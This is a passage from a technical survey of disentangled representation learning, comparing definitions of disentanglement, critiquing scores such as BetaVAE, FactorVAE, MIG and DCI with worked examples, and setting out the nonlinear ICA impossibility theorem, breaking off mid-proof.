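Removing the penalty lowered the MPI3D-toy score from 0.931 to 0.804. Keeping the penalty but replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of feeding in the tokens lowered it to 0.695, so much of the separation seems to come from the architecture. The score rose from 0.443 with 5 tokens, fewer than the seven factors, to 0.907 with 10. Going from 10 to 30 tokens raised a second score, which measures whether each part of the code is specific to one factor, from 0.649 to 0.757. It also spread the information about each factor more widely, which moved the code further from having a single latent for each factor.

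## Competing definitions of a disentangled representation

The scores that came with these methods disagree partly because researchers have never settled on one definition of a disentangled code. The definitions in use agree on easy cases, such as a code for dSprites with one latent for horizontal position and one for vertical position. They conflict when a factor is circular, like an angle, or when two factors are correlated.

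### The informal definition and independence

*Representation Learning* (2012), the review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (journal version 2013), offers less a definition than advice to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. It contrasts this with learning *invariant* features, which leave out whatever a task does not need. For example, an invariant code for recognising faces drops the lighting, while a disentangled code keeps it in a separate part because another task may need it. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) is more specific and proposes that a simple transformation, perhaps a linear one, should recover each factor, ideally from only a few elements of the code. Later papers often required each factor to be recoverable from a single element.

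"One factor, one latent" can mean that each latent depends on only one factor, or that each factor changes only one latent. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) shows the difference with a data set of rectangles whose factors are length a and width b. In the code (a, a², b, b³), each latent depends on one factor, but each factor changes two latents. In a code with the single latent a + b, each factor changes only one latent, but that latent depends on both factors.

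Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, uses the independence-based definition, which calls an encoder disentangled if the density of its codes is a product, p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). The definition does not mention factors, so one can check it without knowing them. But rotated Gaussian latents that mix two factors satisfy it, while a code that exactly copies correlated factors does not. Cunningham first describes disentanglement informally, as one factor changing one component, and then adopts independence as the formal definition.

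### Three separate properties

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, split the informal idea into three properties. They credit Eastwood and Williams with the most explicit definition of this kind, though the two teams worked independently and chose different names:

- *Modularity* (Eastwood and Williams: disentanglement): each latent carries information about at most one factor.
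- *Compactness* (completeness): each factor sits in one latent, or in very few.
- *Explicitness* (informativeness): a simple map, such as a linear one, recovers the factors from the code.

The rectangles show that a code can have some of these properties without the others:

| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit (linear map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | yes | yes | yes |
| (a, a², b, b³) | yes | no | yes |
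| a + b alone | no | yes | no |
| (a + b, a − b) | no | no | yes |
| a constant | yes | trivially | no |

Ridgeway and Mozer would require modularity and explicitness but not compactness. They argue that some factors are more useful when spread over two latents. They also argue that forcing a network to find the smallest code can leave training stuck in a poor solution, while allowing a redundant code gives it many equivalent solutions to find. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) adds that facial expression, for instance, is unlikely to fit into one dimension.

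All three properties depend on a list of factors, and the choice of list can change whether a code counts as disentangled. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that diagonal and width describe the rectangles just as well as length and width do. A rectangle of length 4 and width 3 has a diagonal of 5. Increasing the width to 4 while keeping the diagonal at 5 reduces the length to 3. Under this second list, changing one factor changes both latents of the code (a, b), so the code is entangled.

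### Symmetries

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) try to define the factors themselves. Borrowing from physics, they start with transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest unchanged. In their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) present this definition and the intuitive one as the two that are well recognised.

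Their example is an object on a grid whose edges wrap around, so the object reappears on the left when it steps off the right side. Suppose the grid has four columns and four rows, numbered 0 to 3. The moves form a *group* because two moves in a row amount to another move and every move can be undone. Horizontal moves form a subgroup G_x with four elements (0, 1, 2 or 3 steps right), since a fourth step returns the object to its starting column. Vertical moves form a similar subgroup G_y. Every move combines a horizontal move and a vertical move, whose order makes no difference, so the whole group is the *direct product* G = G_x × G_y.

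Let f(w) be the code that the encoder computes from an image of the state w. It is disentangled with respect to this product if:

1. Every move g has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart: f(g·w) = g·f(w). Mathematicians call such a map *equivariant*.
3. The space of codes splits into two subspaces, such that horizontal moves affect only the first and vertical moves only the second.

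The code f(x, y) = (x, y) represents an object at (3, 1) with the latents (3, 1). A step right moves the object to (0, 1). The step's counterpart in latent space adds 1 to the first latent and replaces 4 with 0, so it also gives (0, 1). Vertical moves never affect the first latent, so the code is disentangled.

Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, *linear* version, in which every counterpart must be multiplication by a matrix. They expect such a code to make it easier for an agent to learn what its actions do. The code (x, y) is not linear, because a step right adds 1 to x in three columns and subtracts 3 in the last. A linear code can place the columns around a circle by encoding x as (cos 90°x, sin 90°x). Column 3 becomes (0, −1), and a step right rotates this by 90 degrees to (1, 0), which is column 0. Encoding y the same way gives four latents for two factors.

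In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) try to prove that any two-latent linear code on this grid is constant. The proof overlooks multiplication by −1. If the numbers of columns and rows are even, a code that records only whether x and y are odd or even is linear but not constant, since each step multiplies one latent by −1. However, this code gives columns 0 and 2 the same value, so a two-latent linear code still can't represent the position.

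The definition does not require its subspaces to line up with individual latents. The code (x + y, x − y) therefore counts as disentangled, because horizontal moves shift it along one diagonal of the latent space and vertical moves shift it along the other. This code is not modular, since both latents depend on both factors. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues show that a constant code also satisfies the definition, so a separate requirement is needed to ensure that the code retains information.

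The group-based definition also depends on a choice of subgroups, much as the three properties depend on a list of factors. When the object in Higgins and colleagues' example can also change colour, one can separate horizontal position, vertical position and colour, or just separate position from colour. Some groups also split in ways that nobody would want. A cycle of six columns is a product of a cycle of two and a cycle of three, so a code could count as disentangled if it separated the column number's remainder after division by 2 from its remainder after division by 3. Higgins and colleagues give a cycle of four as their example, but a cycle of four does not split this way. They assume that the world has a natural decomposition, suggest that an agent could find it by acting, and leave the problem of finding it to later work.

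Caselles-Dupré and colleagues object that still images cannot determine how the symmetries act. Suppose an object's colour cycles from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds produce the same set of images, but the same transformation has different effects in them. Unordered images therefore cannot show how the transformation should act on the codes.

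This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For the nonlinear definition, the counterpart is missing, but the encoder may already be adequate. In one of the paper's experiments, a variant of AnnealedVAE learned the object's two coordinates from still images, and the researchers needed recorded moves only to learn the wrap-around. The linear definition requires more of the encoder, which must arrange the positions on a circle in the order that successive moves reach them. Given four latents and still images, the same kind of model used two latents and ignored the others. Training on moves produced the circles, but the two axes separated only when the researchers built separate subspaces into the model.

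### Causes and interventions

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define disentanglement first for the process that generates the data and then for the code. Each factor is a function of some shared causes, called confounders, and of noise of its own. The image is a function of the factors and more noise. The factors may be correlated through the confounders, but no factor may affect another, so setting factor j to a value v leaves the distribution of factor i alone:

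p(gᵢ | do(gⱼ = v)) = p(gᵢ)

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the factor to a value from outside rather than selecting cases that already have that value. Suter and colleagues give the example of 3D-printed objects, where the printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours. If most red objects are cubes and most blue ones are balls, even a perfect shape latent will have different averages for red and blue objects. The causal test is to paint a cube blue and check whether the shape latent changes.

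A code is disentangled in this sense if it represents the information in each factor, and if intervening on one factor does not change the latents that represent another. Several latents may together represent one factor. The definition does not cover cases where one factor causes another, so the height of the sun and the length of a shadow cannot both be factors.

### Two test cases

An angle and a pair of correlated factors separate these definitions. For the angle, one candidate code is a single number from 0 to 360 and the other is the pair (cos θ, sin θ). For the correlated factors, take height and foot length, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a joint Gaussian distribution and an illustrative correlation of 0.8. One code simply copies h and l. The other keeps h and replaces l with the remainder r = (l − 0.8h)/0.6, which measures how long a person's feet are for their height. The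 table says whether each code counts as disentangled:

| Definition | θ | (cos θ, sin θ) | (h, l) | (h, r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor changes one latent | yes | no | yes | no |
| Independent latents | yes | no | no | yes |
| Modularity, as dependence on one factor | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetry-based, nonlinear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Causal | yes | yes | yes | no |

Encoding orientation as a single number creates a jump between 359 and 0 degrees, where orientations that look almost the same get codes that are as far apart as possible. A single latent that varies continuously around the circle has no jump, but it must rise from its lowest value to its highest and come back down, so it takes every value in between at least twice and gives different orientations the same code. Using the cosine and sine as two latents avoids both problems, but they are not independent, because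 their squares always add up to 1, and they are not compact in the strict sense. Ridgeway and Mozer use this example to argue against compactness, and Suter and colleagues use it to justify several latents per factor. The linear symmetry-based definition goes further and rules out the single number.

The group of three-dimensional rotations is not a direct product of rotations about the x, y and z axes, because the order of rotations matters. Turning an object 90 degrees about the x axis and then the y axis leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues therefore conclude that a disentangled representation has to keep orientation together in one subspace, rather than give each axis its own latent, though it can still separate orientation from colour.

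The definitions based on independence and on causes conflict in the example of height and foot length. The code (h, r) satisfies the independence-based definition because the remainder r is independent of height. But making a person taller without changing their feet would change both h and r, whereas in the code (h, l) it would change only h, so the causal definition accepts (h, l) and rejects (h, r). The symmetry-based definition accepts both codes if height and foot length are treated as quantities that can shift freely in either direction, because it ignores probabilities and allows slanted subspaces.

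Whether l is modular depends on what "carries information about" means. l is a function of foot length alone. However, Ridgeway and Mozer measure modularity by mutual information, and l carries 0.51 nats about height, whereas r carries none, so r would score higher than l on their measure. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the same difficulty with pictures of fruit, where type and colour are different concepts but statistically dependent.

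Correlation also affects training. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated and the model's prior is a product, a disentangled code can never reach the optimal likelihood, so maximising the likelihood favours entangled codes. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with full supervision no code can hold correlated factors in independent subspaces, and proposes conditional independence instead. The code (h, l) passes this test because h is constant among people of the same height and l is constant among people with the same foot length, so within either group neither tells us anything about the other. The code (h, r) fails because h determines r among people with the same foot length.

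### Attempts at unification

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, define disentanglement by two logical conditions on the function m, which maps factors to an image and then to a code. The function is modular if it is a *product function*, m(y₁, y₂) = (m₁(y₁), m₂(y₂)), so that each part of the code depends only on its own factor. It is informative if different factor values always give different codes, or equivalently if some function recovers the factors from the code. For example, if two factors each take the values 0 and 1, a product function sends the four combinations to (a, c), (a, d), (b, c) and (b, d). It is informative only if a differs from b and c differs from d. This rules out constant codes, which the symmetry-based definition allows.

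Earlier that year, they argued that the algebraic, statistical and topological definitions share the same abstract notion of a product and differ mainly in the kind of map they use, such as equivariant maps for symmetries or random maps for statistics. This shared structure does not settle which representations count as disentangled when factors are correlated, because a product function is defined on every combination of factor values, including those absent from the data. If the data contain only images of red cubes and blue balls, they fit both a code that separates colour from shape and one that mixes them.

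Cunningham notes that there is still no universal definition of disentanglement, and applies the independence-based definition near a single data point rather than across the whole data set. Independence makes the mixed second derivatives of the log density zero everywhere, a fact also used in the proof for linear ICA. *Pointwise disentanglement* requires them to be zero only at the chosen point, in local coordinates derived from a distance measure, which can come from a pretrained encoder. The method therefore needs neither a decoder nor an encoder that is invertible everywhere. In tests on several curved spaces with known sources, the method recovered the sources, while the success of ordinary ICA depended on the coordinates used for the observations.

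The condition is weak because finding the axes amounts to diagonalising a symmetric matrix, which is always possible. The axes are unique only if the eigenvalues differ. For two independent standard Gaussians with Euclidean distance, the eigenvalues are equal at every point, so any pair of perpendicular axes satisfies the condition.

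## Disentanglement scores and why they disagree

The definitions describe ideal codes, which trained networks rarely if ever produce. To compare models, researchers compute a disentanglement score, usually between 0 and 1, from the codes of some images and the true factors that generated those images. Carbonneau and colleagues reviewed a dozen scores and sorted them by method. For some scores, researchers hold one factor fixed and find the latent that stays constant. For others, they train a predictor of the factors and examine which latents it relies on, or measure the mutual information between each factor and each latent. In the formulas below, f_k is factor k of K, and c_j is latent j of d.

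### Holding one factor fixed

The BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues published with β-VAE, is the accuracy of a classifier that guesses which factor some images have in common. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, computed it as follows:

1. The program picks a factor at random and draws 64 pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of that factor, while the other factors vary randomly.
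2. It encodes the images, takes the absolute difference between the two codes in each latent, and averages over the 64 pairs.
3. The resulting d averages, labelled with the chosen factor, form one training example. A linear classifier learns from 10,000 of these.
4. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new examples.

If one latent tracks only horizontal position, its average difference is zero whenever the pairs share a horizontal position, so the classifier can easily identify the shared factor. But Kim and Mnih point out that a code can also score 100 per cent when it separates only K − 1 of the K factors. For example, dSprites has four factors if shape is left out, and a code might have latents for only horizontal position, vertical position and scale. When the pairs share a rotation, none of the three averages is zero, and the classifier learns to identify rotation from that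 pattern. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that ignored rotation in this way, and it got a perfect score.

Mixing the factors does not always lower the BetaVAE score. Carbonneau and colleagues built codes from eight factors, with each latent an equal mixture of two factors. The score was still perfect, because fixing a factor shrinks the differences in a pair of latents unique to that factor.

Kim and Mnih's replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses batches of images that share the value of one factor. The program divides each latent's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole data set and records only which latent has the smallest ratio. A majority vote then assigns each latent to the factor that the images most often shared when that latent had the smallest ratio, and the score is the accuracy of this vote. In the dSprites example, the missing rotation now lowers the score to 75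 per cent. When the images share a rotation, the smallest ratio belongs to one of the three latents assigned to other factors, so the vote is wrong on a quarter of the batches.

However, the vote ignores how much smaller the smallest ratio is. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed this code from three independent Gaussian factors:

c₁ = 0.5f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.5f₃
c₂ = 0.4f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5f₃
c₃ = 0.4f₁ + 0.4f₂ + 0.6f₃

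Every latent depends heavily on every factor. Fixing f₁ leaves 62 per cent of the variance of c₁ and about 76 per cent of the variance of the other two, so the vote pairs c₁ with f₁. It pairs c₂ with f₂ and c₃ with f₃ in the same way, so the FactorVAE score is 1.

Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score (IRS) holds the factors of interest fixed, changes the others, and records the largest shift in the latents that should stay constant.

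### Comparing every factor with every latent

Locatello and colleagues describe the other common scores as two-step calculations. The first step fills in a matrix with one number for each pair of factor and latent, and the second reduces the matrix to a single score. Two scores can differ in either step.

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) of Chen, Li and colleagues fills the matrix with mutual information. For each factor, it takes the latent with the most information about that factor, subtracts the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy:

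MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(f_k; best latent) − I(f_k; second-best latent)] / H(f_k)

A factor contributes 1 if a single latent determines it and no other latent carries any information about it. The usual implementation estimates the mutual information by sorting each latent's values into 20 bins and counting.

SAP, from Kumar and colleagues, also takes the gap between the best and second-best latent, but it measures how well each latent predicts the factor by itself. For a continuous factor this is the R² of a linear regression, the share of the factor's variance that a straight line explains. A curved relation therefore lowers the score even if the code is perfectly separated. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of two factors, each uniform between −1 and 1, with latents c₁ = f₁¹⁵ and c₂ = f₂¹⁵. Each latent determines its factor exactly. But the R² is

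(1/17)² / (1/3 × 1/31) = 0.32

and since the other latent explains nothing, SAP is 0.32 as well.

Ridgeway and Mozer's *Modularity* score looks at the same mutual information matrix as MIG from the side of the latents. If θ_j is the most information that latent j has about any factor, its score is

1 − Σ I(c_j; f_k)² / [θ_j² (K − 1)]

where the sum runs over all factors except the best one. The final score is the average over latents. The division by K − 1 makes it lenient. A latent that mixes two of the five factors of dSprites in equal parts, and ignores the other three, gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

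Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores instead of one, known as DCI for *disentanglement*, *completeness* and *informativeness*. A predictor, such as a random forest or a lasso (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero), learns to compute each factor from the whole code. Its internals yield an importance R_jk of latent j for factor k. For disentanglement, divide each latent's importances by their sum to get shares p_jk that add up to 1 over the factors, and compute

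D_j = 1 + Σ_k p_jk log_K p_jk

The sum is minus the entropy of the shares, scaled so that the maximum entropy is 1. A latent that matters for only one factor gets D_j = 1, and one that matters equally for all of them gets 0. The latent that mixes two factors out of five gets 1 − log₅ 2 = 0.57, lower than its Modularity of 0.75. The disentanglement score is the average of the D_j, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance, so unused latents don't count.

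Completeness does the same from the side of the factors. The shares q_jk now add up to 1 over the latents, and

C_k = 1 + Σ_j q_jk log_d q_jk

averaged over factors. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictor, or its error, depending on the implementation.

When there are many factors, the entropy can make D_j low even for a latent that clearly specialises in one of them. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give an example with 11 factors, in which a latent has an 80 per cent share for one factor and 2 per cent for each of the other ten. The ten small shares add up to a lot of entropy, so D_j is only 0.6.

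In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues extended DCI to DCI-ES by adding *explicitness* and *size*. For explicitness, they train predictors of increasing capacity and record how quickly the error falls. A code is more explicit if a linear map can recover the factors from it than if that takes a large network, even if both predict the factors perfectly. Size is the number of factors divided by the number of latents, so a longer code scores lower.

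Researchers in ICA mostly use a different measure, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which later appeared in work on language models. MCC is the average absolute correlation between matched factors and latents, using the one-to-one matching that makes this average highest. It suits theorems that guarantee recovery of the factors up to order, sign and scale, because changing any of these leaves the score the same. With ordinary correlations, MCC penalises curved relations, as SAP does. Using ranks instead of the raw values removes this penalty if the relation always rises or always falls.

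### A copied factor, worked by hand

A model with three latents could encode two independent factors, f₁ and f₂, as (f₁, f₁, f₂). Factor 1 appears in latents 1 and 2, and factor 2 appears in latent 3.

MIG is 0.5, the average of the gaps for the two factors. The gap for factor 1 is 0 because latents 1 and 2 both determine it. The gap for factor 2 is 1 because only latent 3 carries information about it. SAP is 0.5 for the same reason.

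*DCI disentanglement.* Each latent matters for one factor only, so every D_j is 1, and so is the weighted average.

To calculate *DCI completeness*, suppose the predictor relies equally on the two copies. The shares for factor 1 are then ½, ½ and 0, so its score is 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37. Factor 2 scores 1, and the average is 0.68.

For comparison, the table also includes the code (f₁ + f₂, f₁ − f₂), which mixes the factors completely. The two factors are assumed to have the same distribution.

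| Score | Copied: (f₁, f₁, f₂) | Mixed: (f₁ + f₂, f₁ − f₂) |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| MIG | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAP | 0.5 | 0 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 0.68 | 0 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |

The scores disagree on the copied code because of the old dispute over whether disentanglement requires compactness. MIG, SAP and completeness measure whether each factor is encoded in a single latent, while DCI disentanglement and Modularity only measure whether each latent encodes a single factor. Both groups score this code correctly by their own criteria. MCC matches latent 1 with factor 1 and latent 3 with factor 2, so the spare copy doesn't affect its score.

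The mixed code's MCC of 0.71 is more worrying. Each latent has a correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, so a code that fails to separate the factors still scores well above zero. An MCC of 0.7 on a two-factor problem is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement by itself.

The mixed code is also unusually easy to reject with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, because it rotates the factors by exactly 45 degrees. With a 30-degree rotation, fixing f₁ leaves a quarter of the first latent's variance and three quarters of the second's. The majority vote can then identify the fixed factor from which latent varies least, so the FactorVAE score returns to 1 even though both latents still depend on both factors.

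Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, simulated codes that were modular and informative but split a factor between two latents. They measured 1.00 for DCI disentanglement, 0.68 for completeness and 0.49 for MIG, which are close to the values above.

The choice of predictor can change the DCI result. In Carbonneau and colleagues' tests with copied factors, a lasso put all its weight on one copy, so completeness was a perfect 1.0. A random forest gave 0.7 when every factor had two copies and 0.4 when every factor had four. MIG was 0 in both cases, since it only compares the top two latents. It was also 0 for angles encoded as a cosine and a sine, which is arguably the better way to encode an angle.

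### Constructed codes as tests

Hand-built codes are useful for testing scores because nobody has to guess what a network has learned. Zhang and Sugiyama scored ten of them, built from three factors that each take the values 0, 0.1, …, 1. Some of their results:

| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI dis. | DCI comp. | DCI inf. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation of the factors | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
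| Factors in a different order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extra latent with −f₁ | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squares of the factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rotated code mixes all three factors, yet its BetaVAE score is nearly perfect, which confirms the weakness of that score. Its DCI disentanglement and MIG scores are much lower, as they should be.

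Zhang and Sugiyama's definition ties the first part of the code to the first factor, so they count the reordered code as a failure of modularity, which they call misalignment. The scores of 1.00 are errors by that standard, but they are correct on the usual reading, in which the order of the latents doesn't matter.

Kim and Mnih's majority vote matches latents to factors, so a reordered code should score 1. Its score of 0 in the FactorVAE column suggests that the implementation required latent k to match factor k. This would also explain the 0.33 for the code with an extra latent, which pushes the other two out of position. If so, the 0.34 for the rotated code does not show that the ordinary FactorVAE score detects rotations. The MIG of 1.00 for the code with an extra latent is also inconsistent with the formula. Both f₁ and −f₁ determine the first factor, so its gap is 0 and the average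 should be 0.67.

Papers often implement the same score differently, so scores with the same name are not always comparable. For MIG, Chen, Li and colleagues used sampled codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the encoder's means. For SAP, Kumar and colleagues used R², whereas Locatello and colleagues trained a linear classifier.

Zhang and Sugiyama also derived scores directly from the logical definition of a product function. One is the variance of the latents assigned to a factor when that factor is held fixed and the others change. They proved that these scores are perfect exactly when the code is modular, but this guarantee doesn't extend to imperfect codes. Their five versions of the modularity score ranged from 0.05 to 0.80 on the rotated code, depending on how they measured the spread of the latents, such as by diameter or variance.

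Carbonneau and colleagues also tested the scores under conditions that arise with real data. As they added noise to a perfect code, scores based on mutual information dropped quickly, because noise moves values into neighbouring bins. The lasso version of DCI instead scored too high, giving pure noise more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. They also scored a perfect eight-factor code against only some of its factors, as would be necessary if the rest were unknown. Most scores stayed at 1, but Modularity fell because it also counts latents that track something outside the list. Overall, they recommended DCI with a random forest, reported separately for each property and each factor. Its main drawback is that it was by far the slowest score they tested.

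Disentanglement scores are also less reliable for long codes. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning (2022)* examined networks with about 1,000 latents, a hundred times as many as a typical VAE. An untrained network of this size got a FactorVAE score of 61.4 per cent on dSprites, close to many trained VAEs, because with so many latents some will respond to each factor by accident. MIG is biased downward, because among a thousand latents the one most informative about a factor is rarely much more informative than the second. The paper proposes a metric that keeps DCI's entropy formula but fills the importance matrix with mutual information, which cut the time to score one 1,000-latent model from over 14 hours to under 20 seconds.

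Julka and colleagues proposed EDI, a score that uses a small neural network to estimate mutual information without bins. EDI replaces MIG's gap between the top two entries with the largest entry minus the root mean square of all the others. For the copied factor in the worked example, the entries are 1, 1 and 0, so its compactness is 1 − √½ = 0.29. A third copy would lower this to 1 − √⅔ = 0.18, whereas the factor's MIG gap is already 0 with two copies.

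### Agreement on trained models

Scores that fail on constructed codes could still agree on trained models, if those models never produce such codes. Locatello and colleagues tested this by ranking thousands of trained VAEs by each score and correlating the rankings. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* variants, the scores correlated strongly, except for Modularity and, in part, IRS. On the other data sets, which include Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, the correlations were mild. BetaVAE agreed particularly well with FactorVAE, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

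The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores unsurprisingly agree, since they use almost the same test. MIG's agreement with DCI disentanglement is harder to explain because the two measure different properties. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that the length of the code may be responsible. If there are exactly as many latents as factors, and every factor appears in the code, then a perfectly modular code has no spare latents to encode a factor twice, so it must also be compact. VAEs with ten latents are close to this case, so the correlation may be due more to the models than to the scores.

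Even a high correlation leaves room for large disagreements about individual models. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D whose traversals look about equally disentangled:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I model on MIG but clearly lower on DCI. The copied-factor example offers a plausible explanation. DIP-VAE-I penalises unused latents, and Shapes3D has six factors for ten latents, so the model may have split some factors between latents, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

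Later comparisons found less agreement. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code length on Cars3D and SmallNORB, and many pairs of scores ranked the models in weakly related or opposite orders. The code lengths ran from 2 to 64, which would loosen the link between modularity and compactness. They conclude that two people tuning the same method with different scores would choose different models. Julka and colleagues ranked 45 models on Shapes3D. MIG correlated negatively with every other score except the compactness part of their own EDI. DCI agreed with hardly any of the other scores, though Julka and colleagues suspect its predictor needed more tuning. Their sample is small compared with that of Locatello and colleagues, but the results differ enough that one shouldn't expect the scores to agree on a new data set without checking.

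### The need for the true factors

Even a score that behaves well can be hard to compute in practice. All the scores that Locatello and colleagues considered require either many labels for the true factors or the full process that generates the images. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are the most demanding because they require new batches in which one chosen factor is constant. A renderer can produce these for Shapes3D, but for street photographs the factors are unknown. Someone who had the labels could also train on them, but the method would then no longer be unsupervised.

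In 2018, Kim and Mnih called for a reliable disentanglement score that doesn't require the ground-truth factors. Julka and colleagues wrote in 2024 that work on such scores had not progressed well. Chi and colleagues' 2026 flow-matching paper still compares methods on rendered images using the FactorVAE score, which requires those factors.

Zhang and Sugiyama's modularity scores need less labelling because they depend only on which images share a factor's value. An annotator must still know that colour is one of the factors, but can say that two objects have the same colour without naming or measuring it. When Zhang and Sugiyama used a random sample of such comparisons, the variance-based score of the rotated code rose from 0.80 to 0.83, and the imperfect codes stayed in the same order.

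## The 2019 impossibility theorem

A researcher who has images but no labels can't compute the usual disentanglement scores, so they must rely on the training method to find the right code. If the decoder can be any nonlinear function, no method is guaranteed to do so on every data set. Locatello and colleagues proved this in a paper they posted in 2018 and published in 2019. The underlying mathematics is older and comes from attempts to extend ICA to nonlinear mixtures.

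### Infinitely many solutions to nonlinear ICA

In nonlinear ICA, an unknown smooth and invertible function mixes n independent sources into n observed variables. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that without restrictions on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many ways to transform the observations into independent components. It also showed how to construct families of such solutions. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, this work slightly generalises a construction Darmois gave in 1952.

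Height and foot length can illustrate Darmois's construction. They are correlated, so they can't both be independent components as they stand. Keep height h as one component, and replace foot length l with its rank among people of the same height:

z = P(foot length < l | height = h)

Someone with z = 0.9 has longer feet than 90 per cent of people of their height. These ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every height group, so a person's rank is independent of their height. In the earlier Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8, a person one standard deviation above average in both height and foot length has z = 0.63. The remainder r = (l − 0.8h)/0.6 from that example is the same rank on a Gaussian scale. A third variable would be ranked among cases with the same values of the first two, and so on.

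The construction also works in the opposite order, with foot length as one component and height rank among people with the same foot length as the other. It can also start from a mixture such as 2h + l. Each starting point gives a different pair of independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, on independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the sources.

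Non-Gaussian sources rule out the wrong solutions in linear ICA, but not in nonlinear ICA, because an increasing function applied to each component can give it any continuous distribution, including that of a true source, while keeping the components independent. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen adds the condition that the data have no temporal structure. He also notes that the 1999 paper proposed an identifiable version of the problem, which strongly restricts the mixing function.

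Darmois's construction starts from the observed variables and assumes there are as many of them as sources, but a dSprites image has 4,096 pixels and five factors. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) points out that the construction doesn't directly yield a false solution when the numbers differ, but that one can still build false solutions by transforming the latents, as Locatello and colleagues did.

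### The statement

Any set of two or more independent, continuous factors can be reversibly recoded in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every original factor, while the joint distribution stays exactly the same (Locatello et al., Theorem 1).

In symbols, let d > 1 and let z have a density p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d). Then there is an infinite family of bijections f, from the set of possible values of z to itself, such that

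∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, for almost every u

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every possible value u

The condition on the derivatives means a small change in any one factor changes all the new coordinates. "Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) *completely entangled*. The equation below it compares the probabilities that every coordinate lies at or below a given threshold, and these probabilities determine the joint distribution.

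A change of coordinates can easily preserve the joint distribution of the factors or mix them, but doing both at once is harder. Swapping two factors that have the same distribution leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but each new coordinate still depends on only one factor. Replacing a and b with a + b and a − b mixes them but can change the joint distribution. For example, if the values of a and b fill a square, the new coordinates fill a diamond.

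### The proof

Locatello and colleagues build f in four steps. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which maps a value to the probability of drawing a smaller one.

1. *Make each factor uniform.* Replace each value uᵢ by gᵢ(uᵢ) = P(zᵢ ≤ uᵢ), its rank in the factor's own distribution. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. *Make each rank Gaussian.* Apply h = Φ⁻¹ to each rank. The result is a vector of d independent standard normal variables.
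3. *Rotate.* Multiply this vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so the covariance matrix is still the identity, and the new variables are again independent standard normals.
4. *Map back.* Apply Φ to each coordinate, and then gᵢ⁻¹. Every coordinate regains its original distribution, and the coordinates remain independent.

Written as one formula, with g and h acting on each coordinate separately,

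f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))

Only the rotation mixes coordinates. Write n for the Gaussian vector before the rotation, w = An for the vector after it, pᵢ for the density of factor i and φ for the standard normal density. The chain rule then gives

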